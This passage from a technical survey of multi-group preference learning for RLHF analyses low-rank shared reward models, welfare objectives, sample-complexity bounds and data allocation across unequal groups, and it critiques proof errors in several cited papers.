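The first stage extends the single-group argument, in which the curvature of the loss limits how far noise can move the estimate. When the groups are fitted separately, each group's error can point anywhere in d dimensions, so noise in all d directions affects every group's estimate. In the joint fit, all the true vectors lie in one r-dimensional subspace and all the estimates lie in another, so the errors θ̂_m − θ*_m all lie in a single subspace of at most 2r dimensions.

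If that subspace were fixed before anyone collected data, only 2r directions of noise would matter for each group, and the total over M groups would be of order rM/n. But the learner chooses Û after seeing the data, and may choose a subspace that happens to fit the noise. A bound that holds for all candidate subspaces at once has to allow for this. Since a d × r matrix has dr entries, the allowance is of order dr log d. It enters the total only once, because all the groups use the same subspace. Leaving aside the confidence term, Theorem B.2 then gives

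average over groups of ‖θ̂_m − θ*_m‖²_Σm ≤ c × (r + r d log d / M)/n.

Apart from the logarithm, this is the number of unknowns, dr + Mr, divided by the total number of comparisons, Mn.

Du and colleagues use the same technique for regression. They measure how well the learner can fit noise by a Gaussian width. This width is how closely the best-matching candidate lines up with pure noise, averaged over draws of the noise. Using it lets them replace the linear map with a neural network or another class of representations. In their bound, the squared width replaces dk.

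The average error over groups can be small even when one group's estimate is bad, as in the example with 99 groups and one exception. The exceptional group's reward is estimated from its own data alone, so its squared error is of order d/n, but this adds only order d/(100n) to the average. The argument for the average error does not use diversity.

The second stage does use it. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how much the leading directions of a matrix can rotate when the matrix changes a little. The rotation is at most about the size of the change divided by the gap between the leading singular values and the rest. Here the matrix is Θ*, and the change is the matrix of estimation errors. Because Θ* has rank r, its remaining singular values are zero, and the gap is simply its r-th singular value, √(νM). Let ω be the largest angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. Then

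sin²ω ≤ c × (average squared error)/ν.

If the groups barely use some direction, ν is small and a modest average error can go with a large rotation. Under the diversity assumption ν is about 1/r, so dividing by ν multiplies the average bound by r:

sin²ω ≤ c × (r² + r² d log d / M)/n.

This stage is also why the theorem requires the feature assumption and so many comparisons from each group. Theorem B.2 measures errors on the pairs each group compared, while Davis–Kahan requires errors measured in the Euclidean norm in d dimensions. Converting the first to the second works only if each group's covariance Σ_m is close to Σ* in every direction. A group with fewer than d comparisons has no data in at least one direction.

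In the third stage, with Û fixed, the joint loss splits into M separate losses, one for each group's weights. The learner estimates group m's r weights from n comparisons with a squared error of order (r + log(M/δ))/n, where the logarithm makes the bound hold for all groups at once. θ*_m may also lie slightly outside the estimated subspace, which adds at most a constant times sin²ω to the squared error because the weights have a length of order 1. Adding the two errors gives Theorem 3.3, with the r term absorbed into the r² term.

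In this last stage, Û isn't independent of group m's noisy choices, because it depends partly on them. The extra error from this dependence is at most the distance between the subspaces times the size of the group's noise in all d dimensions. That noise is small when n is well above d + log(M/δ), so the dependence adds little error.

### The price of covering the worst group

The worst-group bound is about r times the average bound. Suppose the groups divide evenly into r types, and each type's rewards depend only on its own direction. If all the error in the estimated subspace falls in one of these directions, it affects only one group in r, and each affected group has a squared error r times the average. The diversity assumption allows this case, so a bound proved from the total error alone must cover it.

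The same factor appears in the regression theory. The rate of Du and colleagues given earlier is for a target task whose weights come from a distribution that favours no direction much more than the others. For a fixed target task, which might lie in the worst direction, their bound becomes

k²d log(κ_x n₁)/(c n₁T) + k²/(c n₁) + (k + log(1/δ))/n₂,

up to a constant, where κ_x is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the tasks' covariances. Setting n₁ = n₂ = n, T = M and k = r gives the terms of Theorem 3.3 with a slightly different logarithm. In effect, every group in the multi-group problem is both a source task and a fixed target task.

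A pessimistic learner needs the bound for every group, because it builds a confidence set for each one. Theorem B.2 is not enough, because it bounds only the average squared error across groups. If that average is at most E, at most a tenth of the groups can have a squared error above 10E, but the theorem doesn't show which ones. The extra factor of r in the squared error may still be an artefact of the proof. It corresponds to a factor of √r in the error itself, which equals the gap between the upper and lower bounds in the March 2024 version.

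### When sharing helps

Ignoring confidence terms, the joint fit has a better guarantee than separate fitting when the numerator over n in its bound is smaller. This numerator is d for separate fitting and r² + d r² log d / M for the shared bound that holds for every group. When r² is small relative to d, the shared bound is lower only if M exceeds about r² log d. For the average over groups, M must exceed about r log d.

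With d = 4,096 and r = 5, it takes more than about 42 groups for the average to gain and more than about 210 for every group to gain. Adding features hardly changes these thresholds, because d enters through its logarithm. The number of shared qualities matters much more, and going from r = 5 to r = 10 raises the number of groups needed for the worst-group bound from about 210 to about 850.

| Setting | Separate fitting | Joint fit, average group | Joint fit, worst group |
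|---|---|---|---|
| d = 4,096, r = 5, M = 100 | 4,096 | about 1,700 | about 8,500 |
| d = 4,096, r = 5, M = 1,000 | 4,096 | about 175 | about 880 |
| d = 24, r = 3, M = 24 | 24 | about 12.5 | about 38 |

The first row shows no gain for the worst group with 100 groups, even though the model has only about a twentieth as many unknowns as separate fitting. Both numbers come from upper bounds, so the joint fit isn't necessarily worse there. A cautious learner can also compute both estimates, split the failure probability equally between the two families of confidence sets, and use the smaller set for each group.

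With 1,000 groups, the worst-group expression falls to about 880. If both bounds have the same constant, each group then needs between a fifth and a quarter of the comparisons that fitting each group separately would require for the same guaranteed error.

The last row uses the sizes from the simulation in Zhong and colleagues' 2026 revision. The worst-group expression is above d, so Theorem 3.3 does not predict that every group gains. Theorem B.2 predicts a gain only on average. If the simulation shows every group gaining at these sizes, the joint fit does better than its guarantee.

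### Each group still needs more than d comparisons

The condition on n limits the gain further. With 4,096 features, Theorem 3.3 applies only if each group supplies well over 4,096 comparisons, so it doesn't cover groups with 2,000 each, however many groups there are. The March 2024 version nevertheless claims that its theorem allows individual rewards to be learned from on the order of r² comparisons. The rate alone would suggest this, but the same theorem also requires n to be well above d.

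Once each group has enough data for the theorem to apply, it can offer greater accuracy from the same amount of data. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, with r = 5, δ = 0.05 and all the hidden constants equal to 1. For an error of at most 0.1 in every group, separate fitting needs about 410,000 comparisons per group and joint fitting about 89,000. For an error of 0.5, separate fitting needs about 16,400. The joint-fit formula gives about 3,500, but this is below d, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The saving is therefore greatest for accurate reward estimates and smallest when comparisons are scarce and a rough estimate is enough.

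Counting the unknowns does not suggest that such a strict condition is needed. With 1,000 groups there are only about 25 unknowns per group, so a few hundred comparisons from each might be enough if the learner could combine them efficiently. The proof does not show this because it requires each group's data to cover all d directions. The regression theorem of Du and colleagues has the same condition for its source tasks.

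Du and colleagues do not impose this condition on the target task, which needs only more than about k samples. A developer who has learned the subspace from large groups could therefore hope to add a small group later with little data. With r = 5, the developer would estimate five weights for the new group instead of 4,096. However, this result is for regression with Gaussian noise, and Theorem 3.3 gives every group the same n. The new group's preferences must also lie in the subspace learned from the earlier groups.

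### What the constants hide

The comparisons in the table are only indicative because they treat all constants as equal. The constants for separate and joint fitting both grow with the range of possible rewards. For separate fitting, this dependence comes through the curvature factor 1/γ. The constant for joint fitting also depends on κ and on the ratio C_max/C_min. The ratio appears because the proof converts errors on compared pairs into ordinary lengths, which can divide the squared error by C_min, and later converts back, which can multiply it by C_max. The proof for separate fitting measures errors on compared pairs throughout, so its constant does not include this ratio.

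It is hard to keep all these constants small when there are many features. As before, L and B bound the lengths of the feature and parameter vectors. The squared length of a feature difference is then at most 4L², and its average equals the sum of the d eigenvalues of Σ*. If the eigenvalues are all equal, each is at most 4L²/d, and a group's typical reward gap is at most 2LB/√d. For LB = 2 and d = 4,096, this bound is 1/16, and a group with that gap chooses the response it prefers only 51.6% of the time.

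Groups with clearer preferences need either a larger LB, which increases 1/γ exponentially, or features that vary much more in some directions than in others. To allow a typical gap of 1 while keeping LB = 2, the ratio C_max/C_min must be at least 256. Multiplying 880 by 256 gives about 225,000, far above the 4,096 for separate fitting. In practice the joint fit could still be much better, since the proof assumes the worst case each time it converts between the two ways of measuring error. But with real language-model features, a developer can't assume the gain in the table's second row is guaranteed.

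The bound is for the best joint fit, but an ordinary optimizer might stop at a worse one. Du and colleagues note that concurrent work by Tripuraneni and colleagues includes an efficient algorithm for regression with standard Gaussian inputs. For a related regression problem with penalties on the size of the matrices, they cite results under which gradient descent from a random start reaches the best solution. Neither result covers choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

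### When the shared structure is only approximate

Theorem 3.3 assumes that every group's parameter vector lies exactly in the shared subspace. Suppose one group among a thousand also cares about a quality outside that subspace. The group has little influence on the estimated subspace, so the estimate misses part of its reward however many comparisons it supplies. Its confidence set still shrinks as n grows and eventually excludes the true parameters. Pessimism no longer protects the group, because the lowest value over the set can exceed the group's true value. A larger r makes this less likely, but the bound grows in proportion to r².

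Du and colleagues give a version for regression that does not fix the rank in advance. It penalizes large matrices and replaces the rank with an intrinsic rank, the squared sum of the singular values of Θ* divided by the sum of their squares. If Θ* has two singular values of 1 and eight of 0.1, its exact rank is 10 but its intrinsic rank is about 3.8, because small singular values add less to the intrinsic rank than large ones. The learner does better than it would by fitting the target task alone when the intrinsic rank is well below Tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖, the sum of the covariance's eigenvalues divided by the largest of them. This ratio equals d when the features vary equally in all directions, and is much smaller when a few directions dominate.

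The leading terms in the softer version's bound fall as one over the square root of the sample size, which is slower than in the exact low-rank case, where the excess squared error falls as one over the sample size. The softer version also assumes that the target task's parameters follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance matches the pattern of the source tasks, and it bounds the expected error over that distribution. Groups that care strongly about a minor direction are rare under this distribution, so they have little effect on the bound even if their own error is large.

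## Other kinds of structure shared between groups

Groups can share structure other than a linear subspace of known features. They may judge responses by shared qualities that the learner has to discover, they may fall into a few types, or their preferences may depend on age or expertise. Each assumption lets the learner use one group's comparisons to learn about another. As before, r is the number of shared dimensions, M the number of groups and n the number of comparisons per group, although the papers use other letters.

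### A shared representation

Park and colleagues replace the shared matrix with a shared function. Person m's reward is

R_m(s, a) = ⟨θ_m, ψ(φ(s, a))⟩,

where ψ turns the d known features into r new ones and θ_m holds that person's r weights. The learner knows φ, r and a class of candidates for ψ, such as neural networks of a given size. It fits ψ and all the weights jointly by maximum likelihood. The theory again needs diverse weights and enough comparisons per person, about d if ψ is linear. It also requires that any two candidates that predict nearly the same rewards be nearly the same function, up to a rotation.

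The output is one pessimistic policy per person. Leaving out curvature factors, each person's suboptimality is at most a constant times

C × √(r(Q + log(1/δ))/(Mn) + (r + log(M/δ))/n).

C is a coverage coefficient, and Q is the log bracketing number of ψ and all M weight vectors together. For a linear ψ, Q is about dr + Mr, so the term under the root is (r² + dr²/M)/n, which matches the linear low-rank theorem up to logarithms. A more flexible ψ raises Q, but the increase is spread across the M people.

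The curvature factors are much larger for the shared term. If rewards lie between −2 and 2, these factors multiply the shared first term by about 10 million and the second term by about 3,200. Under this bound, making the contribution from learning ψ small takes thousands of times as many people as a count of unknowns suggests.

A companion theorem covers a person who joins later. The developer freezes the learned ψ and fits only r new weights, much as in the regression theory of Du and colleagues, but Park and colleagues state the result for a newcomer with as many comparisons as everyone else. They also prove a lower bound on the error of a constant times Λ√(r/n), where Λ is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient. Adding people can't remove this error, because each person's weights are still unknown.

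For a single policy, they first combine the rewards for each response:

Agg_α(s, a) = (1/α) log((1/M) Σ exp(α R_m(s, a))).

This approaches the average reward as α goes to zero and the smallest reward as α goes to minus infinity. The bound has nearly the same form, with an unstated constant that depends on α, and the lower bound is again of order Λ√(r/n).

The limit differs from max-min welfare as defined above. In the earlier example with three options, a coin toss between A and C gives each half of the population an expected value of 1/2, but its aggregated reward is 0 because either response is worth 0 to one of the halves. The theorem therefore covers compromise on each response rather than on average across responses.

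### Clusters of people

Training a language model for every person is rarely practical, so Park and colleagues also consider K clusters with one policy each. The data record who made each comparison but not which cluster each person belongs to. The method learns ψ from everyone's comparisons, then chooses K weight vectors and assigns each person to one of them so that the observed choices are as probable as possible. It outputs these assignments and a policy for each cluster.

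Up to constants and logarithms, the average suboptimality per person is at most the fourth root of

rK/n + rQ/(Mn) + D².

D measures how badly people fit their clusters. For each person, it takes the largest difference, over all candidate rewards, between the expected log-likelihood of that person's comparisons and that of their cluster's comparisons, and then averages over people. Adding clusters reduces D but raises the first term.

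Because of the fourth root, halving the error takes sixteen times the data even when D is zero. The first term doesn't fall as more people join a cluster, although pooling their comparisons should improve the estimates. The theorem therefore supports clustering as a way to train fewer models, but it doesn't show that clustering reduces the number of comparisons needed. It also requires data that cover every policy. The method doesn't use pessimism, because the confidence sets would have to allow for every possible assignment of people to clusters.

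### Rewards that follow from context

Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe each person by a context vector x of d_x numbers known to the developer, such as age and education level. The reward is xᵀΘφ(s, a), where the unknown d_x × d matrix Θ has rank r. In their first simulation, with d_x = 20, d = 29 and r = 3, the low rank reduces the number of unknowns from 580 to 138. Group labels are a special case in which, for a person in group m, x has a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere.

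The learner estimates Θ from part of the data by gradient descent on two thin factors, refits the reward in the resulting subspace with the rest, and then applies pessimism. The guarantee assumes that gradient descent starts close to the true Θ. With N comparisons in total, the suboptimality is of order

C* × √(((d_x + d)r + log(1/δ))/N).

The number of people doesn't appear in the bound because the number of context variables, d_x, need not grow with it. When the context variables are group labels, d_x = M and N = Mn, so the main term under the root is (r + dr/M)/n. This is the linear theory's rate for the average group. It is enough for utilitarian welfare but does not bound the error for the worst group.

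If the developer knows each user's context, the policy can adapt to it. Otherwise the method produces a single policy for a target population, and the developer must know that population's mix of contexts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on college students' feedback and then used by preschool children. A reward fitted without context would suit the students. A contextual reward can instead be averaged over the children, but C* will be large if the students' comparisons provide little information about children.

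One suggested extension of the theory to Nash welfare takes logarithms of rewards, provided the transformation is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. The logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero, so this works only if rewards stay at least a fixed distance above their minimum.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the method had lower suboptimality than two methods that estimated Θ without the rank restriction. The advantage was largest at rank 1 and had shrunk by rank 5. Another test used real prompts and model responses from the PersonalLLM benchmark, but Lee and colleagues generated the user contexts and built a low-rank matrix to produce the choices. Neither test shows whether real preferences have low rank.

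### Shared low-rank adaptation

Developers often fine-tune a language model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes its weight matrices and adds a product of two thin matrices to each. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reward models, with one of the two thin matrices shared by everyone. Person m's d₁ × d₂ parameter matrix is the starting matrix plus BW_m, where B is the shared matrix and has r columns. The reward must be smooth in these parameters but need not be linear.

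With d₁ = d₂ = 4,096, r = 8 and 100 people, full fine-tuning has about 16.8 million parameters per person, separate LoRA has 65,536, and LoRA with a shared B has about 33,100. Most of the reduction comes from LoRA, and sharing B can at most halve LoRA's parameter count per person when d₁ = d₂.

The learner produces a pessimistic policy for each person. Up to constants and logarithms, the suboptimality is at most the square root of

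r(d₁/M + d₂)/(nν) + (rd₂ + log(M/δ))/n + (1/ν)√(T/M) + b_m.

In the matrix formed by placing everyone's true updates side by side, T is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the r-th, and ν is the r-th squared singular value divided by M. The last term, b_m, is the squared distance between person m's true update and its best shared approximation. Only the first two terms vanish as n grows. Liu and colleagues give a sample size proportional to one over the target error, but the square root in their theorem implies a sample size proportional to one over the target error squared.

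On a dataset of human judgements of Reddit summaries, their reward models predicted choices with 74.65% accuracy using Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

| Approach | Shared part | Known in advance | Squared error bound, main terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, representation | Function ψ | r, class of ψ | (r² + dr²/M)/n if ψ is linear | One policy per person, or one for an aggregated reward |
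| Park and colleagues, clusters | ψ and K weight vectors | r, K, class of ψ | √((rK + r² + dr²/M)/n + D²) if ψ is linear | K policies |
| Lee and colleagues | Matrix Θ | r, contexts, target population | (d_x + d)r/N | One policy, adapted to context or not |
| Liu and colleagues | Matrix B | r, starting model | r(d₁/M + d₂)/(nν) + lasting error | One policy per person |

### A claimed bound for max-min welfare

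*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) directly targets the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method fits each group's reward separately, which works poorly when the worst-off group is also small. When Mukherjee and colleagues replicated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment, the minority's results came near the majority's only once the minority had about 20% of the data.

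In their alternative, group m's parameters are Bw_m, where the r columns of B represent common traits and the weights w_m are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner knows the group labels and r, and seeks one policy that maximizes the lowest group value minus a KL penalty with coefficient β.

They first claim that every group's parameter error, measured on all groups' comparisons, is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N)). A group with ten comparisons would then get the same accuracy as one with ten thousand. This can't be true in general, because with two groups and r = 2, the columns of B can be the two groups' own parameter vectors, and the joint fit is then equivalent to two separate fits. The proof starts from a sum in which each group's error is measured only on its own comparisons, then treats one group's error as if it were measured on all groups' comparisons.

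According to a second theorem, the shared fit beats separate fitting by a fixed margin whenever the two lead to different policies. The theorem assumes that every candidate reward separates every pair of responses on some prompt. This assumption never holds, because the class of candidates includes the all-zero reward, which separates no pair.

The sample-complexity theorem states that suboptimality of at most Δ requires no more than

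N = constant × max{(d + log(1/δ))C*²/(γ²Δ²), A((log|Y| + 2)/g)⁴}

comparisons in total. |Y| is the number of possible responses, A collects coverage, curvature and β, and g is an entropy gap. This is the formula for large g, and for small g the second term still grows as 1/g⁴ up to logarithms. Mukherjee and colleagues call it the first sample-complexity guarantee for the max-min objective, but Zhong and colleagues had already proved a max-min bound in March 2024.

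The entropy gap comes from Lemma 4.1, which shows that the worst-off group under the max-min policy is the one whose Gibbs distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most evenly spread. A group's Gibbs distribution is the best policy for that group alone under the KL penalty. The probability it gives to response a is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(R_m(s, a)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. The gap g is the difference between the highest entropy and the next highest among the groups.

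A small example contradicts the lemma. Take one prompt, three responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

| Group | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Gibbs entropy | Value under the max-min policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 4.77 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.73 |

No response gives the second group more than it gives the first, so the max-min policy is the second group's Gibbs distribution, which chooses *a* 91% of the time. The second group is clearly worse off, but the first has higher entropy because it likes two responses equally. This higher entropy doesn't mean that the policy serves the first group badly.

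The proof has two errors. It drops the constant that makes each Gibbs distribution sum to 1, although this constant differs between groups. It then replaces an average over the max-min policy with an average over each group's own Gibbs distribution.

The equivalence does hold in some cases, such as when the reference policy is uniform, every group's lowest reward is zero, and the groups' rewards are positive multiples of one another. The group with the weakest preferences then has both the highest entropy and the lowest value. Equal normalizing constants alone aren't enough, because the max-min policy then makes two groups with different Gibbs distributions equally well off, whatever their entropies.

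The learner doesn't need to identify the worst-off group. If every estimated group value is within 0.1 of the truth, the smallest estimate is within 0.1 of the smallest true value. Confusing two groups that are almost equally badly off does little harm, so the 1/g⁴ term is probably a by-product of the proof.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In the film-review task, both groups wanted short text, but the minority also wanted it to be positive. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred step-by-step explanations. The scores below are the minority's averages.

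| Minority share | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The shared method did better at every share on reviews, but on mathematics only at shares up to 10%. In a dialogue task with a 1% minority, the method raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, compared with 0.032 when training used the true scores.

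The low-rank restriction can't explain the gains on reviews and mathematics, because it excludes nothing in those experiments, which have two groups and set r to 2 or 16. The benefit may come from how gradient descent trains the additional layer. Separate fitting scored higher on mathematics with a 1% minority than with a 5% minority, which suggests considerable variation between training runs.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

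Suppose 40% of people prefer A to B by 4 units of reward, and 60% prefer B to A by 2. On average A is better by 0.4, so it is the utilitarian choice. The first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second 12%, for a pooled rate of 46%. A learner that assumes a single cluster therefore fits a reward that puts B ahead by 0.14, and picks B.

The learner makes the wrong choice more often as data accumulate. With 100 comparisons from randomly chosen people, the pooled rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the learner picks A by luck about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, it almost never picks A, and the utilitarian loss settles at 0.4. The average loss relative to giving each cluster its own policy is 1.6, and it falls entirely on the people who prefer A.

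This error appears as D in the clustering bound of Park and colleagues. If candidate reward gaps can be as large as 4, D is about 1.7 with one cluster, however large n is, and zero with two correctly identified clusters.

An average bound may not show which groups bear such an error. If the learner assumes r = 1 in the earlier example of 99 similar groups and one exception, the best single direction is the majority's, and the shared model captures none of the exceptional group's reward. In the bound of Liu and colleagues, the lasting error averaged over groups is only about 0.10 under the square root, before constants. For the exceptional group, b_m adds another 1.

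The contextual model can merge people in the same way. It assigns the same reward to any two people with the same recorded context, so if that context includes age and education but not medical training, a doctor and a patient of the same age and education count as one type.

When comparisons are labeled, a developer can check for this kind of error by comparing the model's predictions with each person's held-out choices. In the two-cluster example, the model predicts that each person chooses A 46% of the time, while the actual rates in the two clusters are 98% and 12%. Twenty held-out comparisons per person would usually reveal the difference. Subtler mismatches take more comparisons to detect, and the smallest groups have the fewest available to hold out.

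## Unequal amounts of data across groups

So far, every group has supplied the same number of comparisons, but real datasets are rarely so even. The dataset for a medical assistant might contain thousands of comparisons from patients and a hundred from clinicians. If the learner discards the group labels, the patients' preferences largely determine the reward. Keeping the labels lets the learner estimate a separate reward for clinicians, but much less precisely than the one for patients.

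### What pooling does to a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues proved an early bound on the harm from pooling in 2024. They measure how differently two groups choose by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a group u, take some other group j, and let ε be the amount by which u is further from j than any other group is. If ε is positive, any mixture of the other groups is at least ε away from u. The pooled choice probabilities give weight η to group u, where η is its share of the feedback, and weight 1 − η to such a mixture. They therefore differ from u's own by at least ε(1 − η). In terms of reward parameters, this becomes

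‖θ_pooled − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where D limits the length of the feature vector.

A second theorem states that the policy's loss for the group, relative to the best policy for that group alone, is at least a constant times ε(1 − η). However, the proof sketch bounds the loss by the squared distance between the rewards, which would replace ε(1 − η) with its square. For ε = 0.2 and a 10% share, ε(1 − η) is 0.18 and its square is about 0.03. A group does worse under any single shared policy than under its own, so neither version shows how much of the loss a better welfare rule could avoid.

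Their experiment shows the effect of group size more clearly. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, trained one reward model on the pooled data, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage is already there at 2:1, where the model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would.

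### The smallest sample and the worst coverage

With labels, the learner builds a confidence set for each group and scores a policy by its lowest welfare over all the sets. For utilitarian, Nash and max-min welfare alike, the 2026 revision by Zhong and colleagues bounds the suboptimality by

c × C* × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ))/n).

This is the reward-error bound for the joint fit, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. When groups supply different amounts of data, n becomes min n_m, the size of the smallest sample. Zhong and colleagues mention this rule only while describing their simulation. It is easy to justify, because a learner could discard comparisons at random until every group had as many as the smallest, and the theorem for equal samples would then apply. Keeping the surplus should help, especially in estimating the shared subspace, but it does not tighten the bound.

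Suppose three groups supply 9,000, 900 and 100 comparisons. If the learner fits each group's reward separately and the groups are otherwise alike, group m's error radius is proportional to 1/√n_m, so the smallest group's radius is about 9.5 times (√90) the largest group's. Under the min n_m rule, these 10,000 comparisons give the same bound as 300 split evenly. Adding 100 comparisons from the smallest group would lower the bound by 29%, but adding 9,000 from the largest would not change it.

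The coverage coefficient is also a worst case over groups:

C* = max_m ‖Σ_m^(−1/2) φ(π*)‖,

where φ(π*) and Σ_m are, as before, the best policy's average features and the covariance of group m's own comparisons. C* depends on which responses a group compared, not on how many comparisons it made, so even a group with 9,000 comparisons can have poor coverage.

The bound divides the largest coverage coefficient by the square root of the smallest sample size, even when the two belong to different groups. If the group with 900 comparisons has a coverage coefficient of 10 and the other two groups have coefficients of 1, the bound is proportional to 10/√100 = 1. The largest ratio for any single group is 10/√900, or about 0.33, so the bound is three times as large as it needs to be.

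The guarantee can be tightened further for utilitarian welfare, because it averages the groups' penalties. With equal coverage and separate fitting, the average radius in the 9,000/900/100 example is about 48% of the smallest group's radius. Compared with an even split of the same 10,000 comparisons, this uneven split makes the guarantee about 2.8 times worse for utilitarian welfare and 5.8 times worse for max-min.

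A developer could also improve the bound by leaving out the smallest group. Dropping that group, which has 100 comparisons, would cut the error radius to a third, but the welfare measure would no longer include it.

### Who pays for missing data

Pessimism protects against errors about a poorly sampled group, but it can make another group worse off. Suppose policy P has an estimated value of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.9 for group 2, and policy Q has an estimated value of 0.8 for both. The uncertainty penalty is 0.4 for group 2 under Q, because that group has provided few comparisons of the responses Q gives, and 0.05 in the other three cases.

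| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Utilitarian | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, estimated | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Q, estimated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P, after penalties | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Q, after penalties | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

All three rules prefer Q when they use the estimates alone, but P once the penalties are applied. If the estimates are right, group 1 loses 0.3 and group 2 gains 0.1 when P is chosen over Q, because the developer collected too little data from group 2. The caution is still reasonable, because the data can't rule out that group 2's true value under Q is 0.4, in which case P would be the better policy under all three rules.

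Only more comparisons from group 2 can change the choice from P to Q, because each rule would still choose P even with no uncertainty about group 1. If group 2's penalties shrink as one over the square root of its sample size, its sample must grow by a factor of about 1.3 before max-min welfare switches to Q, 2.0 for Nash welfare and 3.1 for utilitarian welfare.

The algorithm of Mukherjee and colleagues instead subtracts the same penalty from every group's value, and pools everyone's comparisons to calculate it. If group 1 had compared Q's responses often enough, the penalty on Q would be small and the learner would choose Q. Q is the better choice if the estimates are right, but choosing it leaves group 2 unprotected if they are wrong.

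### Dividing a fixed budget

Before collecting data, a developer can choose how many comparisons to get from each group. Suppose there are N comparisons in total and group m's error radius is c/√n_m, where n_m is the number of comparisons from that group and c is the same for every group. The best way to divide the N comparisons depends on which quantity the developer wants to keep small.

For max-min welfare, the natural quantity to minimize is the largest radius. The group with the fewest comparisons has the largest radius, so the best division gives each group N/M comparisons.

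Suppose instead that group m has weight w_m, perhaps its share of the population, and the developer wants to minimize the weighted sum of the radii, Σ w_m/√n_m. At the best division, moving one comparison from one group to another must not help, so an extra comparison has to be worth the same everywhere. Its value to group m is proportional to w_m/n_m^(3/2). Setting these values equal gives

n_m proportional to w_m^(2/3).

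The third target is the variance of the weighted average of the groups' estimated values. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, and the variance is proportional to Σ w_m²/n_m. The value of an extra comparison is now proportional to w_m²/n_m², so

n_m is proportional to w_m.

This example uses weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 and a budget of 10,000 comparisons. The table scales the errors so that a group with 10,000 comparisons would have a radius of 1.

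| Division | Largest radius | Weighted sum of radii | Standard error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 each | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| 7,900 / 1,700 / 400 | 5.0 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| 9,000 / 900 / 100 | 10.0 | 1.35 | 1.00 |

The lopsided division from the earlier example is the best one for estimating a population-weighted average, and a simple random sample of the population would produce roughly the same division. However, it gives poor estimates for the smallest group. Moving to the two-thirds rule halves that group's radius and raises the standard error of the average by only 4%. With equal weights, as in the utilitarian welfare used here, all three targets lead to an equal division.

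Groups that are harder to learn about should get more data. For example, when group m's radius is c_m/√n_m, the max-min allocation makes n_m proportional to c_m². To minimize the variance of a weighted average, each group's amount of data should be proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of a single observation. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) derives a similar rule for expert labels on records of decisions made in stages. Unless a constraint binds, the optimal probability of requesting a label at each stage is proportional to the standard deviation of what that label would add to the score.

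Many developers will already have an uneven dataset and a little money to extend it. If a developer has 9,000, 900 and 100 comparisons from three groups and can buy 2,000 more, max-min would put the first 800 into the smallest group and split the other 1,200 equally between the two smaller groups. Both would then have 1,500, and the largest radius would fall from 10 to about 2.6. Adding 20% more data would cut the worst group's error by about three quarters.

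### Sampling where the learner does badly

These divisions are fixed in advance, whereas in multi-distribution learning the learner chooses which of k data distributions to sample from as it collects data. The goal is to find one predictor whose worst error across the k distributions is within ε of the best achievable.

According to *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), non-adaptively drawing the same number of samples from each of k distributions takes more than about k log|H|/ε² samples in total, where |H| is the number of candidate predictors. This is k times the number needed to learn one distribution. Adaptive sampling takes only about k log(k/δ)/ε² samples beyond those needed for one distribution. The learner can fit a predictor, test it on a small sample from each distribution, and draw more from those where it does badly.

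For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces log|H|. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs (d + k)/ε² samples, up to lower-order factors. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, d + k is 1,100 and dk is 100,000, so adapting would reduce the data requirement about 90-fold if the constants were equal.

Adaptive sampling requires returning to the sources repeatedly, which is inconvenient when the sources are people. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) reviews how many rounds this takes. If some predictor is perfect on every distribution, the number of rounds only needs to grow in proportion to log k. Otherwise, the earlier algorithms with the optimal sample size all need a number of rounds that grows as a power of 1/ε.

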